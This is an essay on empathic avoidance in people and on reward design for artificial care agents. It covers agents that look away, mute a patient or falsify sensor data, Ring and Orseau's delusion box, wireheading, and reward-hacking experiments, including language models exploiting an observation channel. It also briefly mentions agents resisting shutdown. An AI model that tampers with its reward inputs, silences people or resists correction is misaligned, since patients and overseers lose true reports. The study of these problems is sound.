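An experiment could separate the wish to avoid unpleasant knowledge from the wish to keep an excuse by telling every chooser in advance that she will learn the other person's payoff after she chooses, whatever she does. Not asking would then no longer spare her the knowledge, but she could still say that she hadn't known when she chose.

The stakes in all these games are also small sums of money. A stranger who gets $1 instead of $5 is hardly in distress, and the chooser never sees the stranger's face or hears them complain. The games therefore give only indirect evidence about how people respond to suffering, though they give good evidence about how people treat information.

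In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron and colleagues (2019) had participants choose repeatedly between two decks of photographs of faces, without asking them for a donation. With one deck, participants had to try to feel what the person in the picture felt, and with the other, they described the person's outward appearance. They chose the describing deck more often. They also tended to avoid empathy when the people in the photographs were happy, even though sharing that feeling should have been pleasant. Participants rated empathy as harder work than describing, and those who found it harder avoided it more.

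A reward for low perceived distress does not easily explain why participants avoided sharing happiness, but a wish to avoid mental effort does. The same wish could have contributed to their avoidance of sharing sadness. Both decks showed people's faces, so participants could still see the feelings they declined to share.

### Concern that outlasts escape

People do often attend to suffering, possibly because sympathy involves more than personal distress, a bad feeling that a person wants to be rid of. It also includes empathic concern, which is a wish for the other person to be better off. Someone who feels only distress can get rid of it by leaving, but leaving does nothing to satisfy concern.

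C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this difference in a series of experiments that began in the early 1980s. In the best-known version, a participant watched another student apparently receive electric shocks and then could take her place. Some participants could soon stop watching if they declined, while others would have to watch the remaining shocks. Participants with little concern for the victim tended to help only when escape was difficult. Those with strong concern mostly helped even when they could easily have left.

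The design separates concern from a wish to stop *seeing* something unpleasant. It does less to rule out a reward based on what a person believes, because someone who leaves still knows that the shocks are continuing. If sympathy works as Byrnes thinks, a participant with strong sympathy could help because they expect to keep feeling bad at home otherwise. An artificial agent whose reward module remembers the distress it has seen would behave the same way.

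The participants had also already seen the victim's distress when they made their choice. The experiments therefore don't show whether concerned people seek out distress they don't yet know about, which is where the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest. Some people clearly do, since, as Zaki points out, they watch telethons and documentaries that they know will expose them to suffering. But these viewers may be unusually compassionate or have other reasons for watching.

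### Approval

Byrnes's own answer to his puzzle is partly that people seek approval. They enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion, and to earn that admiration they have to be around when somebody is suffering. Byrnes also uses approval to explain why people often feel better after helping than before they learned of the problem. If they felt only sympathy, helping would just relieve their distress and return them to how they felt at the start.

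Wanting approval can also give people a reason to avoid learning about others' suffering. Byrnes observes that we judge people's compassion by how they treat someone suffering in front of them. If Alice does not know that Bob is suffering, we can infer almost nothing about her from her failure to help. Once she is dealing with him, we blame her unless she helps or is visibly upset that she can't. A person who fears that blame can avoid it by not finding out about the suffering, as long as nobody notices that she chose not to.

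This fits the games with hidden payoffs, where ignorance gave choosers an excuse. It may also help explain why, in Grossman (2014), fewer people avoided the information when they had to state whether they wanted it. Grossman suggested that actively choosing ignorance may look worse than failing to ask. Exley and Kessler discuss this result, but they found a similar fall in avoidance when there was no conflict and so no need for an excuse, which complicates Grossman's explanation.

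### Feelings that come unasked

People sometimes share others' feelings too quickly to decide against it. Zaki reviews evidence that newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and that adults copy facial expressions within a fraction of a second, without noticing and even when it interferes with what they are trying to do. Byrnes adds that anxiety keeps attention on its object, so someone worried about a friend may be unable to think about anything else. To the extent that attention is involuntary, people cannot look away even if they want to.

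When someone is close to a sufferer, involuntarily sharing the sufferer's feelings makes it hard to stay unaware of them. At a distance, the same tendency can lead people to avoid finding out, because a person who knows she can't help feeling another's pain has good reason to cross the street before she gets close. The personal distress that Davis and colleagues measured seems to work this way.

The automatic response can also change. Zaki describes a study in which researchers recorded the brain activity of doctors and other people as they watched someone being stuck with needles. The doctors' response was already weaker 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Zaki interprets this as doctors protecting themselves from a feeling that would make their work exhausting or impossible. A surgeon has to look closely at the patient, so she can't protect herself by turning away.

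## Can an agent outside a simulator be rewarded on a partner's actual state?

Outside a simulator, an agent's reward can only be based on an estimate of its partner's state, and the agent may be able to influence that estimate. The estimate can be close to the actual state if the partner is a machine with a good gauge, but not nearly as close if the partner is a person. A designer can avoid part of the problem by training the agent in a simulator and then switching off its learning, but the agent then stops correcting its mistakes.

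### What a true-state term needs

A reward term based on the partner's true state needs four things. The partner must have an internal variable that represents how well it is doing. The variable must have a set point, because drive is the distance from that point. The reward module must receive a reading of the variable, and the agent must not be able to alter or close the channel that carries the reading.

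| What the term needs | Simulated agent | Robot | Animal | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variable | Energy level | Battery charge | Several, such as temperature and blood sugar | The same bodily ones, but none for welfare as a whole |
| Set point | The designer's choice | The designer's choice | The body's own, which can shift | Clear only for some bodily variables |
| Reading | Exact | Close estimate | Implant or outward signs | Sensors, outward signs or answers |
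| Channel the agent can't alter or close | Yes | In part | Rarely | Rarely |

A simulated partner meets all four conditions because a programmer wrote it that way. In the first experiments by Yoshida and Man, none of the agent's actions could interfere with the reading.

An agent outside a simulator can come close to being rewarded on a partner's actual state if the partner is a robot, because the designer can pick battery charge as the variable and choose its set point. The robot's electronics can't measure the charge directly, so they estimate it from the voltage and the current that has flowed in and out, and the estimate gets worse as the battery ages. This error is usually small enough to ignore. The bigger problem is getting the report to the agent. If the report travels by radio, the agent can lose it by driving out of range. The partner also has to send it. Mohamed and colleagues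 point out that autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another, and they may have no more reason to report their needs.

Animals have real homeostatic variables, and an implant can transmit some of them. But an animal's set points can move. A fever raises the temperature the body defends, so an agent rewarded for keeping a sick dog at its normal temperature would learn to cool the dog while the dog's body was trying to warm up. Implants also require surgery, so most agents would have to rely on outward signs. Yoshida and Man cite research on inferring internal states from the faces of mice and monkeys.

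### Why a person has no single gauge

A person has the same bodily variables as other animals, and a robot could help someone keep their blood sugar near a target. But a person's welfare is much broader than that, and there are at least three obstacles to turning it into one drive.

Combining several variables into one drive requires a common scale. Suppose a person's hunger is 0.3 from its set point and their pain is 0.4. If drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, it is 0.5. Removing the pain lowers it by 0.2 and removing the hunger lowers it by 0.1, so the agent treats the pain first. If the designer had measured hunger in units half as large, the same hunger would count as 0.6 and the drive would be 0.72. Removing the hunger would then lower it by 0.32 and removing the pain by only 0.12, so the agent would bring food first, although nothing about the person had changed.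 For a robot, the designer can set the scale by how far each variable can move from its set point before the robot stops working. That test also works for a person's temperature, but it can't determine how much loneliness should count the same as a given amount of toothache.

Many things that matter to people also have no set point. Drive counts a departure in either direction as bad, but there is no correct amount of friendship or knowledge beyond which more would make a person worse off. And someone training for a marathon or mourning a friend may be far from comfortable without wanting anyone to fix it.

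The third obstacle is that people care how others help them. Byrnes, in *Social drives 1*, observes that sympathy on its own gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to put them into an "experience machine" of pleasant illusions against their will. He thinks people mostly refrain because they also want approval. An artificial agent whose only drive is coupled to its partner's mood would have no such restraint. Because the drugs really would improve the partner's mood, even perfect access to that mood would not protect the partner from an agent rewarded on a badly chosen variable.

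A designer can avoid much of this by giving the robot a narrower goal. A robot that only has to keep a patient's temperature or hydration within safe limits needs a few well-defined readings, and it can leave the rest of the patient's welfare to the patient.

### Training on true states, then stopping

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a reward only while it is learning. Suppose a designer trains a care robot in a simulator. The reward module reads the simulated patient's true state, while the policy receives only what the robot's camera and microphone would pick up. The designer then copies the policy into a real robot and freezes it, so the robot's experiences no longer change how it chooses actions. The real robot receives no reward, so it gains nothing by turning its camera away to keep a favorable estimate of the patient's state.

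Mohamed and colleagues divide information in a similar way, since their agents receive one another's records only during training.

This kind of training should also teach the robot to look. The simulated patient's distress lowers the reward whether or not the camera is pointing at the patient, so the robot has to find the distress and relieve it. Yoshida and Man did not test a true-state reward combined with a policy that sees only a display.

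Freezing what an agent has learned isn't enough if the agent still plans, because planning gives it a score to improve, which a frozen policy lacks. Sanyal's hand-written controller, for example, learns no policy but picks the plan that it predicts will leave it in the best condition. If a planner like this could cut off its source of information about the partner's energy, and predicted that this would reduce its own distress, it would have a reason to do it from its first day in use.

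But a frozen policy can neglect a partner because of what it learned in training. Suppose that looking lowers the agent's reward by 0.02, helping lowers it by 0.4 and the partner's distress lowers it by 0.5. Helping a partner in distress then leaves the agent 0.1 better off, before subtracting the 0.02 for looking, so looking raises its average reward only if the partner is in distress more than 20% of the time. If simulated patients are in distress only 10% of the time, the agent learns not to look. It still won't look on a real ward where half the patients are in distress.

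Real displays will also differ from simulated ones. A policy trained on the five-number display in Yoshida and Man's experiments would have learned to read signals that no living face produces. Designers can vary the simulated displays so that the policy learns to cope with differences, but they need some idea of how real displays vary.

Periodically retraining the robot on what it recorded in use could bring back the incentive to look away each time, because those recordings don't contain the patients' true states. The designer would have to estimate the patients' distress, perhaps from the robot's own camera, and an hour in which the camera faced the wall could count as an hour without distress.

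### Agents that keep learning

Some designs keep learning, as the brain does in Byrnes's account, where reward signals update a person's desires throughout life. Someone who finds an activity they used to like completely miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. Byrnes allows that some learning happens once and then stops, as when a young animal imprints on a parent.

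If the care robot kept learning this way, it would need a signal about its patient for as long as it worked. Without one, helping would use energy and earn no reward, and the robot would gradually stop helping. If the reward were based on the robot's estimate of the patient's state, earlier training on true states might only delay its learning to look away.

Byrnes uses the example of a spider to describe how such a change could happen. An animal's reward function can detect a big spider in view but not one that is merely nearby. The animal sees the spider, closes its eyes and feels better. It may stay wary for a while, because a hidden spider has a lot in common with a visible one. But the hidden spider never brings a penalty, so the animal eventually learns the difference and stops avoiding hidden spiders. Similarly, a robot whose reward module registers only the distress on camera could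 lose its concern for a patient in the next room.

Yoshida and Man's worlds also helped the partner by ending the episode if the partner starved, a feature the robot would lack. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* notes that terminal states in simulators are often just a transition to the next episode. Outside a simulator, a patient can die while the robot goes on working and learning, and the death adds no penalty unless the reward module detects it.

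### The case for machines that can be hurt

Despite these difficulties, some researchers want artificial agents to have feelings of this kind. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on its cognitive and performative side, and that overlooking affect promotes sociopathic behaviour. They call for AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Co-author Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist, says in Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI "must do more than decode the internal states of others". He argues that it must also plan and behave as if the harm and benefit to others were happening to itself. Crable describes a design in which certain internal variables represent the machine's "integrity" or "health" and the machine tries to keep them in balance.

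The experiments on coupled agents support part of this argument, since agents that only observed a hungry partner let it starve. But an agent has to decode a person's state before it can treat that state as its own, and feeling the state more strongly doesn't make the decoding more accurate. If the reward module registers only what is in view, a higher coupling weight raises both the reward for relieving distress and the reward for turning away from it.

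Vulnerability could even make looking away easier. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment*, which has the same lead author, suggests simulating agents whose sensors wear out or lose precision when energy is low. If such an agent has to spend energy to keep its sensors accurate, and suffers because of what they detect, it has a reason to let them degrade. It would then perceive less of its partner's distress without having to turn away.

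The paper also acknowledges the risk that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. It responds that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be more open to correction because they share our priorities. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

### Faces, sensors and answers

An agent can look at a human partner's face, measure their body or ask them how they are. The face is the closest equivalent to the display in Yoshida and Man's experiments, but its link to feeling is much looser than in their simulation. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined the common assumption that one can readily infer a person's emotional state from their facial movements. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for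 Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. It found that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, that similar movements can express different emotions, and that a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion.

Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a test of the same assumption with actors. Barrett reasons that if scowling evolved to communicate anger, famous actors should scowl when they portray anger and only then. The researchers used machine learning to analyse the actors' faces and found that the actors portrayed the same emotion in different ways and that similar poses didn't reliably express the same emotion.

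Better software won't necessarily solve this. Technology Networks' *Facial expression analysis tells us little about emotion* reports that some companies have experimented with programs that track job applicants' faces during interviews. Barrett and her co-authors argue that such programs may detect facial movements but not what they mean psychologically. A program that also uses voice, posture and the situation might do better.

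This evidence is limited here because it concerns categories such as anger and sadness, and the actors were posing. A coupled drive needs only the degree of distress, which may be easier to read than the kind of emotion.

Facial expressions can badly mislead a reward module when distress is rare, even if they are fairly informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 patients are in distress, that 60% of those look distressed, and that 10% of the comfortable patients do too. Fifteen patients then look distressed, and nine of them are fine. Four others suffer without showing it. If the reward module judges distress by facial expression alone, the agent gets no reward for helping those four, even if it never looks away from anyone.

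Sensors on the body don't depend on what a person chooses to show, but many of their readings are ambiguous. For example, the heart beats faster during fear, exercise and excitement. Thermometers and glucose monitors measure something much better defined, and they come closest to reading a person's true state if temperature or blood sugar is what the designer wants to regulate.

Asking people how they are can reveal things that no sensor measures, such as whether a struggle seems worthwhile to them. But people can't answer continuously, and infants and unconscious patients can't answer at all. People also have reasons to distort their answers. Byrnes notes that people can use real or feigned emotions to manipulate someone who cares about their wellbeing. For example, a patient might groan because he has learned that it brings the robot sooner, or claim to be fine because he dislikes fuss.

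### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 rules out some of these readings. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company therefore can't deploy a robot that reads sadness or anxiety from its workers' faces just to treat them more kindly. Elsewhere the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires deployers to inform the people exposed to it.

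The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Its recitals don't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so the definition excludes a system that detects fatigue in drivers to prevent accidents, and probably a hospital robot that detects pain. It probably also excludes a robot that asks a worker to type how she feels, because her answer isn't biometric data.

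Narrow bodily variables are easier to define and measure than a person's general emotional state, and designers in Europe also face fewer legal restrictions when they use them.

### A reading is still an estimate

However good the instrument, the partner's state doesn't reach the reward module directly. It goes through a chain:

state → display → sensor → data → estimate.

The display can be a face, a spoken answer or the level of sugar in a drop of blood. Helping changes the partner's actual state, at the start of the chain. The agent may also be able to make the estimate more favorable by changing something later in the chain.

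*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives an early example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes, and so might close its eyes and never clean anything up. The paper traces the problem to the usual setup in reinforcement learning, where the agent experiences its reward directly even if it sees only part of the world. A real office is clean or dirty whatever the robot perceives, but the designer has to base the reward on an imperfect view of it.

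In the same example, a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make some on purpose. A reward for reducing drive discourages an agent from hurting its partner so that it can then relieve the partner, just as it discourages an agent from starving itself. This protection works only if the reward module detects the rise in drive, and it doesn't stop the agent from closing its eyes.

Amodei and colleagues add that there is always a reward based only on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true goal. To compute it, the robot would have to track the probability of each possible state of the office, given everything it has done and seen. The expected drive does this for a partner's hunger. So a reward that uses estimates isn't bound to fail, but Amodei and colleagues warn that the equivalent reward is often too complicated to use in practice.

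### Muting, blocking and altering

An agent can stop a partner's distress from showing without relieving it. It could frighten a crying child into silence or take away a patient's call button. If the reward depends on the partner's report, the agent could press for a cheerful answer. Amodei and colleagues warn that when a human is part of the process that produces the reward, an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it.

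Blocking the sensor is usually easier. The agent can turn its camera away, leave the room, stand beside a machine that drowns out the cries, or let dust build up on the lens.

The agent might instead alter the data after the sensor produces them. It could play yesterday's recording of a contented patient to its reward module, or overwrite the stored number for the patient's pain. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute any reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it.

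Muting can be the worst of these for the partner. A robot that silences a patient keeps everyone else from noticing the distress, and the silencing may itself do harm. If the robot only turned its camera aside, a nurse walking past could still hear the patient.

### The delusion box

Five years before the closed-eyed robot, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had described data-altering in a general form. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. When the world produces an observation o_world, the agent receives

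o = d(o_world),

and the agent itself chooses the function d. At first d changes nothing.

Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. One maximises reward, which arrives as part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1. It can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. The agent doesn't know at first that it has the box, but it will start using it no later than when the probability it gives to having one exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. This threshold is 91% for an agent that expects 0.9 and 67% for one that expects 0.5. An agent that expects less reward therefore needs less certainty before it deceives itself, and an agent whose partner is hard to help expects little reward.

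An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box, as does an agent that tries to predict its observations. The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the outside world from fabricated observations.

LessWrong's *Delusion box* describes the device as a way for an agent to sabotage its own source of information. This is true of the goal-seeker and the predictor, which have to replace their observations of the world. The reward-maximiser only has to replace its reward, so it can still receive all other information unaltered.

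### How looking away differs from tampering

An agent that looks away leaves its reward module without information about its partner, while an agent that tampers gives the module false information. Muting the partner can have either effect, because a silenced partner may give no sign of its state or may convincingly appear comfortable.

A reward that removes the gain from looking away can still leave a large gain from tampering. In the earlier example of a partner who may need help, an agent scored on the expected drive checks on the partner and helps if needed, with an average loss of 0.20. If the agent can instead feed its reward module a steady picture of a comfortable partner, and the module accepts it, the loss falls to zero.

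Looking away usually takes much less skill than falsifying data, because an agent can learn it by trial and error alone. To falsify its data, a robot needs access to its own software or wiring. A measure that prevents one may have no effect on the other. If a partner robot digitally signed its battery reports, the agent could no longer forge them, but it could still drive out of radio range.

Looking away and tampering would also leave different traces for inspectors. If a robot looks away, its record has gaps, and inspectors can count the hours in which it had no view of the patient. A robot that tampers may leave a complete record in which the patient always appears well.

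A tampering agent may watch the world more closely than an honest one. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose surroundings can rewrite its program. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reward-maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive unaltered, because its reward is assured as long as its program stays intact. It therefore needs accurate information about threats. A robot that had falsified its patient's readings might watch the patient closely in case he called someone to repair the robot.

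## Which reward designs remove or weaken the incentive to look away?

Two designs reduce the incentive to look away the most. One bases the reward on the average distress across all the states the partner might be in, and lets that average rise while the partner is out of view. The other has the agent judge its plans by how they would affect the partner rather than by what its sensors would show. Both need a good model of the partner. Independent sensors and rewards for paying attention can make up for some of the model's weaknesses, but each adds drawbacks.

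### Charging for uncertainty

An agent scored on the expected drive gains nothing on average by staying ignorant, because uncertainty about the partner raises the expected drive. Yoshida and Man could build this into their agent with a small change. Their decoder learns to predict the partner's energy, and the agent squares the prediction. If the decoder learned to predict the *squared* energy instead, the same training would produce the average of the squares, which is the expected drive, and the agent would not need to represent probabilities.

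But the decoder learns from the agent's own energy levels. When a blurred display fits several levels, the decoder averages over the levels at which the agent has shown that display. A well-fed agent has rarely been at −1, so its decoder would decode a blurred display as mild hunger. The designer would have to correct the decoder for how often partners go hungry.

The expected drive also leaves an incentive to look away when the planner has information that the reward module lacks, and it does nothing to stop an agent from feeding the module false data.

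### A belief that worsens out of view

While the partner is out of view, the module needs a rule for updating its estimate. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, a partner last seen at High has a 1 − 0.9^t chance of being Low after t steps without food. Its drive is about 3.0 at Low and 0.05 at High.

| Steps since the partner was High | Chance of Low | Expected drive | Drive of the likeliest state |
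|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.26 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 47% | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 52% | 1.59 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.97 | 3.0 |

If the agent looks at step 5, the score falls to 0.05 with probability 59% and rises to 3.0 with probability 41%. The average is still 1.26, so looking does not itself lower the expected score.

A module that uses only the most likely state as its estimate behaves much worse. For six steps, the estimate is the most comfortable state possible, so looking can only worsen the score. When the estimate jumps to 3.0 at step 7, looking can only improve the score.

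Expecting an unseen partner to get hungrier also gives the agent a reason to feed it. The agent's reward falls a little with every step the partner goes without food. If the module registers that the partner got the food, a meal at step 5 brings the expected drive back to 0.05, which is worth 0.60 in reward at a coupling weight of 0.5.

All of this depends on the module's estimate of how fast hunger returns. If that estimate were 2% per step instead of 10%, the expected drive at step 5 would be only 0.33, and an agent could gain by staying away from a partner that is probably much hungrier.

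### A sensor the agent cannot affect

A designer can also feed the reward module from a sensor that the agent's actions can't influence, such as a monitor on a patient's wrist. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a general test for this, using a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent can use a variable to get more reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions to that variable and on to the reward. If no chain leads from the agent's actions to the sensor's accuracy, the agent can't gain by making the sensor less accurate. The test can only rule incentives out, because a chain doesn't prove that the agent would gain from using it.

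Giving the reward function a separate sensor can backfire if the agent finds a way to interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act. For example, a robot that covers its only camera can't see where it is going, but it can wrap a patient's wrist monitor in foil without losing any information it needs to act.

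Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect a reward process indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. The sensor also has to go wherever the partner goes, and a human partner has to agree to wear it. A simpler option is a reflex that turns the robot's camera towards any loud cry, regardless of the policy's output. This resembles the involuntary attention that Byrnes thinks keeps people thinking about a suffering friend, but it only works for partners who cry out.

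### Judging plans by what happens to the partner

A planner that scores its plans by the reward it expects may choose to face a wall. If it instead scores them by what its present world model predicts will happen to the partner, turning to the wall no longer scores well, because it does not feed the partner.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed this as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He starts from his own dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, because he can't hear them, and judges that they are reasonably happy. His concern is about the dogs in his mental model, so he has reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong. His formula for an agent is

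u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q)·u_q(h, z).

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is one possible history of the hidden states. The agent works out how good each possible history is and averages these values, weighted by probability. If u_q is minus the partner's drive, the formula gives minus the expected drive.

This design also uses one model for both planning and scoring. In the earlier example of the crying partner, turning the camera away kept the penalty at 0.25 because the cry affected only the planner. With a shared model, the cry affects the score too. Turning away leaves the predicted penalty at 0.5, so the agent does better to help, which reduces its reward by 0.4.

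Hibbard supports the idea with two worked examples, which he says are not a general proof. In the first, the agent sees two of the three on-off variables in a small world and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. The variables follow a predictable sequence except for a random change on 1% of steps, so an agent that overwrote its view would eventually lose track of them. The agent therefore leaves its view alone. In the second example, an agent that keeps watching predicts correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a deluded one.

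Hibbard concludes that such agents keep observing because they need accurate estimates to score well. That is true in his examples, where the agent is rewarded for matching a hidden variable. A coupled agent is rewarded when its partner is well, so a better estimate is useful only if it can lead the agent to help more effectively.

The designer also has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and it may fail. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that errors in the model become errors in the utility function.

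*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that utility functions defined over states of the world do not always prevent self-delusion, because some of them directly favour it. For example, the distress recorded in a robot's log is part of the state of the world, so a robot that wanted this number to be low could edit the log.

### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

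Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards, where the reward depends on the agent's beliefs instead of its latest observation. In their example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. An ordinary learner gets the most reward by covering the lens with these pictures and facing the goal area. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, the pictures earn it nothing, provided its beliefs track the real diamonds.

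The reward function has to decode those beliefs correctly, but retraining can change how the agent stores them. One version of the agent might store "90% sure the partner is well" as (0.9, 0.1), and the next as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model. A designer can have the agent plan as if its present model will keep making the decisions. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to influence its model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

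Another of their conditions matters a lot for an agent that can walk away from its partner. Predicting future observations requires a model to keep track of something only if a later observation could reveal it. The diamonds meet this condition because the agent can clear its lens and see them again, but a patient behind a door that the robot never reopens does not. The robot's model could stop representing the patient, and a reward computed from the model would then leave him out. Regular visits that the robot can't cancel would make keeping track of him useful for prediction.

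### The bucket experiments

The closest existing experiments use tomato plants instead of a partner. In one task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, an agent waters tomato plants and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. If it steps onto a square with a bucket, every plant looks watered to the agent, as though it had put the bucket over its head.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used this task in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* to test whether an agent can protect itself by judging new experience by its present values. When the agent receives a reward it did not expect, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores the behaviour of both copies by its current estimate of what is valuable, and learns from the experience only if that doesn't lower the score. The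 agent therefore rejects an experience that would teach it to stand in the bucket, because a copy that stands there waters fewer tomatoes.

Over ten runs, these agents watered about as well as agents trained on the true number of watered plants, while ordinary learners exploited the bucket. But Opryshko and colleagues gave the agents two things that a robot with a patient would lack: initial practice in a version of the world without a bucket and, for scoring the two copies, a model of the world in which the bucket deceives nobody. The result therefore shows that judging by present values works when someone provides such a model, but not whether an agent could learn one. The method also needs much more computing, since every check requires two rounds of training and simulation.

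To save computation, the check runs only when a reward differs from what the agent predicted. If partners had often wandered out of view during practice, and the estimated distress had fallen to zero each time, a coupled agent would already expect this relief, so the check would not run on experiences of turning away.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the tomato-watering task to four language models without training them on it. Three of them scored higher on how the plants looked than on how many they had really watered. GPT-5-mini had the largest gap, 13.26 against 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The result is weak evidence of a wish to look away, because the prompts did not tell the models what earned reward. In a different task, telling one model the goal raised its real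 score from −9.06 to 21.96, so the lack of a stated goal may also explain part of the gap in the tomato task.

### Distress the agent only believes in

A reward module that registers only visible distress will gradually teach the agent that hidden distress doesn't matter, like the animal in Byrnes's example that closes its eyes and stops fearing the spider. *Social drives 1* suggests that brains avoid this because some learning happens before the reward. A predictor learns what usually accompanies a visible spider, and it triggers a real penalty when the animal believes one is nearby, even if it can't see it. Because these penalties continue, the animal keeps avoiding hidden spiders.

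Byrnes's essay *Against empathy-by-default* explains why the penalty has to be real. It argues that feelings generalised from one's own experiences to similar experiences of others fade once reward fails to follow. Byrnes is responding to Beren Millidge's proposal that this generalisation makes empathy arise automatically. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, which looks similar, until the first bite. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the feeling disappears because no pleasant touch follows. Byrnes argues from everyday examples and gives no experiments, but a reinforcement learner also lowers its value estimate for anything that repeatedly brings less reward than predicted.

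If an artificial agent's predictor is trained at every step to predict what a camera-based detector will report, it learns to predict no distress for partners behind the agent's back, because the detector reports none when the camera faces the wall. The designer can prevent this by training the predictor only while the partner is in view. But then nothing corrects its false alarms about absent partners, and a robot might go on reacting to the pain of a patient who went home healthy last week. Byrnes gives another example of misplaced concern, which is working to improve the lives of teddy bears.

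### Paying for attention

A designer could keep the estimate unchanged and add a reward for looking. In the earlier example, an agent scored on the drive of the mean lost 0.125 by looking away and 0.20 by looking and helping if needed, so a bonus of just over 0.075 would make it look. An agent with the memoryless score and a comfortable default would need a bonus of just over 0.20. Once an agent has looked, its share of the partner's distress is enough to make it help.

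A bonus for looking is hard to set when looking takes time away from helping. Suppose the agent in Yoshida and Man's row of five positions can see the partner's display only from the partner's own position. Fetching a meal then means losing sight of the display for eight steps. If the partner is at −0.5, the meal earns the agent about 4.4, so with a bonus above roughly 0.55 per step, the agent would do better to keep watching and leave the partner unfed.

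A penalty for uncertainty avoids this problem. Adding a penalty of w times the variance of the partner's state to the drive of the mean gives the expected drive, which in effect includes a bonus of the right size for attention. The penalty is zero once the agent knows how its partner is doing, and it grows back only as fast as the partner's state becomes uncertain again.

A reward function could also depend on the agent's own actions and withhold reward whenever the agent turns its camera away. Everitt and colleagues note that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward based on the full record of actions and observations can always rule out tampering with its inputs. In the extreme, though, the designer would have to specify the right action in every situation, and could then program the agent to take it.

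Approval would have to come from somebody else, such as a nurse who rates the robot's care. The reward would then depend on another estimate, because the nurse sees only part of what the robot does. The robot could earn good ratings by facing the patient whenever the nurse walks past. It could also learn to look away if the nurse marked it down only for distress it had noticed, just as some people stay ignorant to escape blame.

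### Too much checking and too much food

Any design that penalizes ignorance of the partner's state can make an agent intrusive. Suppose the food-sharing module assumes hunger returns with a probability of 30% per step when the true rate is 10%. Two steps after the partner's meal, the module estimates a 51% chance that the partner is Low, but the true chance is 19%. A look then lowers the agent's drive by 0.47 on average. This is more than the 0.29 increase the agent avoids by eating when its own state is High, so it would skip its own meal for a look that mostly corrects the module's overestimate of the partner's hunger.

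The same error can lead to overfeeding. Suppose that in the row of five positions, the module's estimate of the partner's energy use was 0.006 per step, twice the true rate. If the agent fed the partner by that estimate without looking, the partner would gain 0.003 per step and go from its set point to the upper limit of 1 in about 333 steps, the same time it would have taken to starve. The agent could prevent this by looking occasionally.

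A well-calibrated module reduces both problems, but a patient may dislike even a useful check. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with a reason to learn more about a user's preferences "forcefully interrogates the user". The reward must also count the harm the checks do. If the coupled drive covers only hunger, the robot receives no penalty for waking the patient every ten minutes to ask about it.

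### Partners who exaggerate

A module with a memory has some protection against the feigned distress that Byrnes describes, because it can take into account how recently the partner ate. A memoryless module would treat a cry soon after a meal the same as a later one. Suppose a partner at Low always cries, and a partner at High cries a quarter of the time in the hope of more food. One step after a meal, the chance that the partner is at Low is 10%, and a cry raises it to 31%. Seven steps after a meal, a cry raises it from 52% to 81%.

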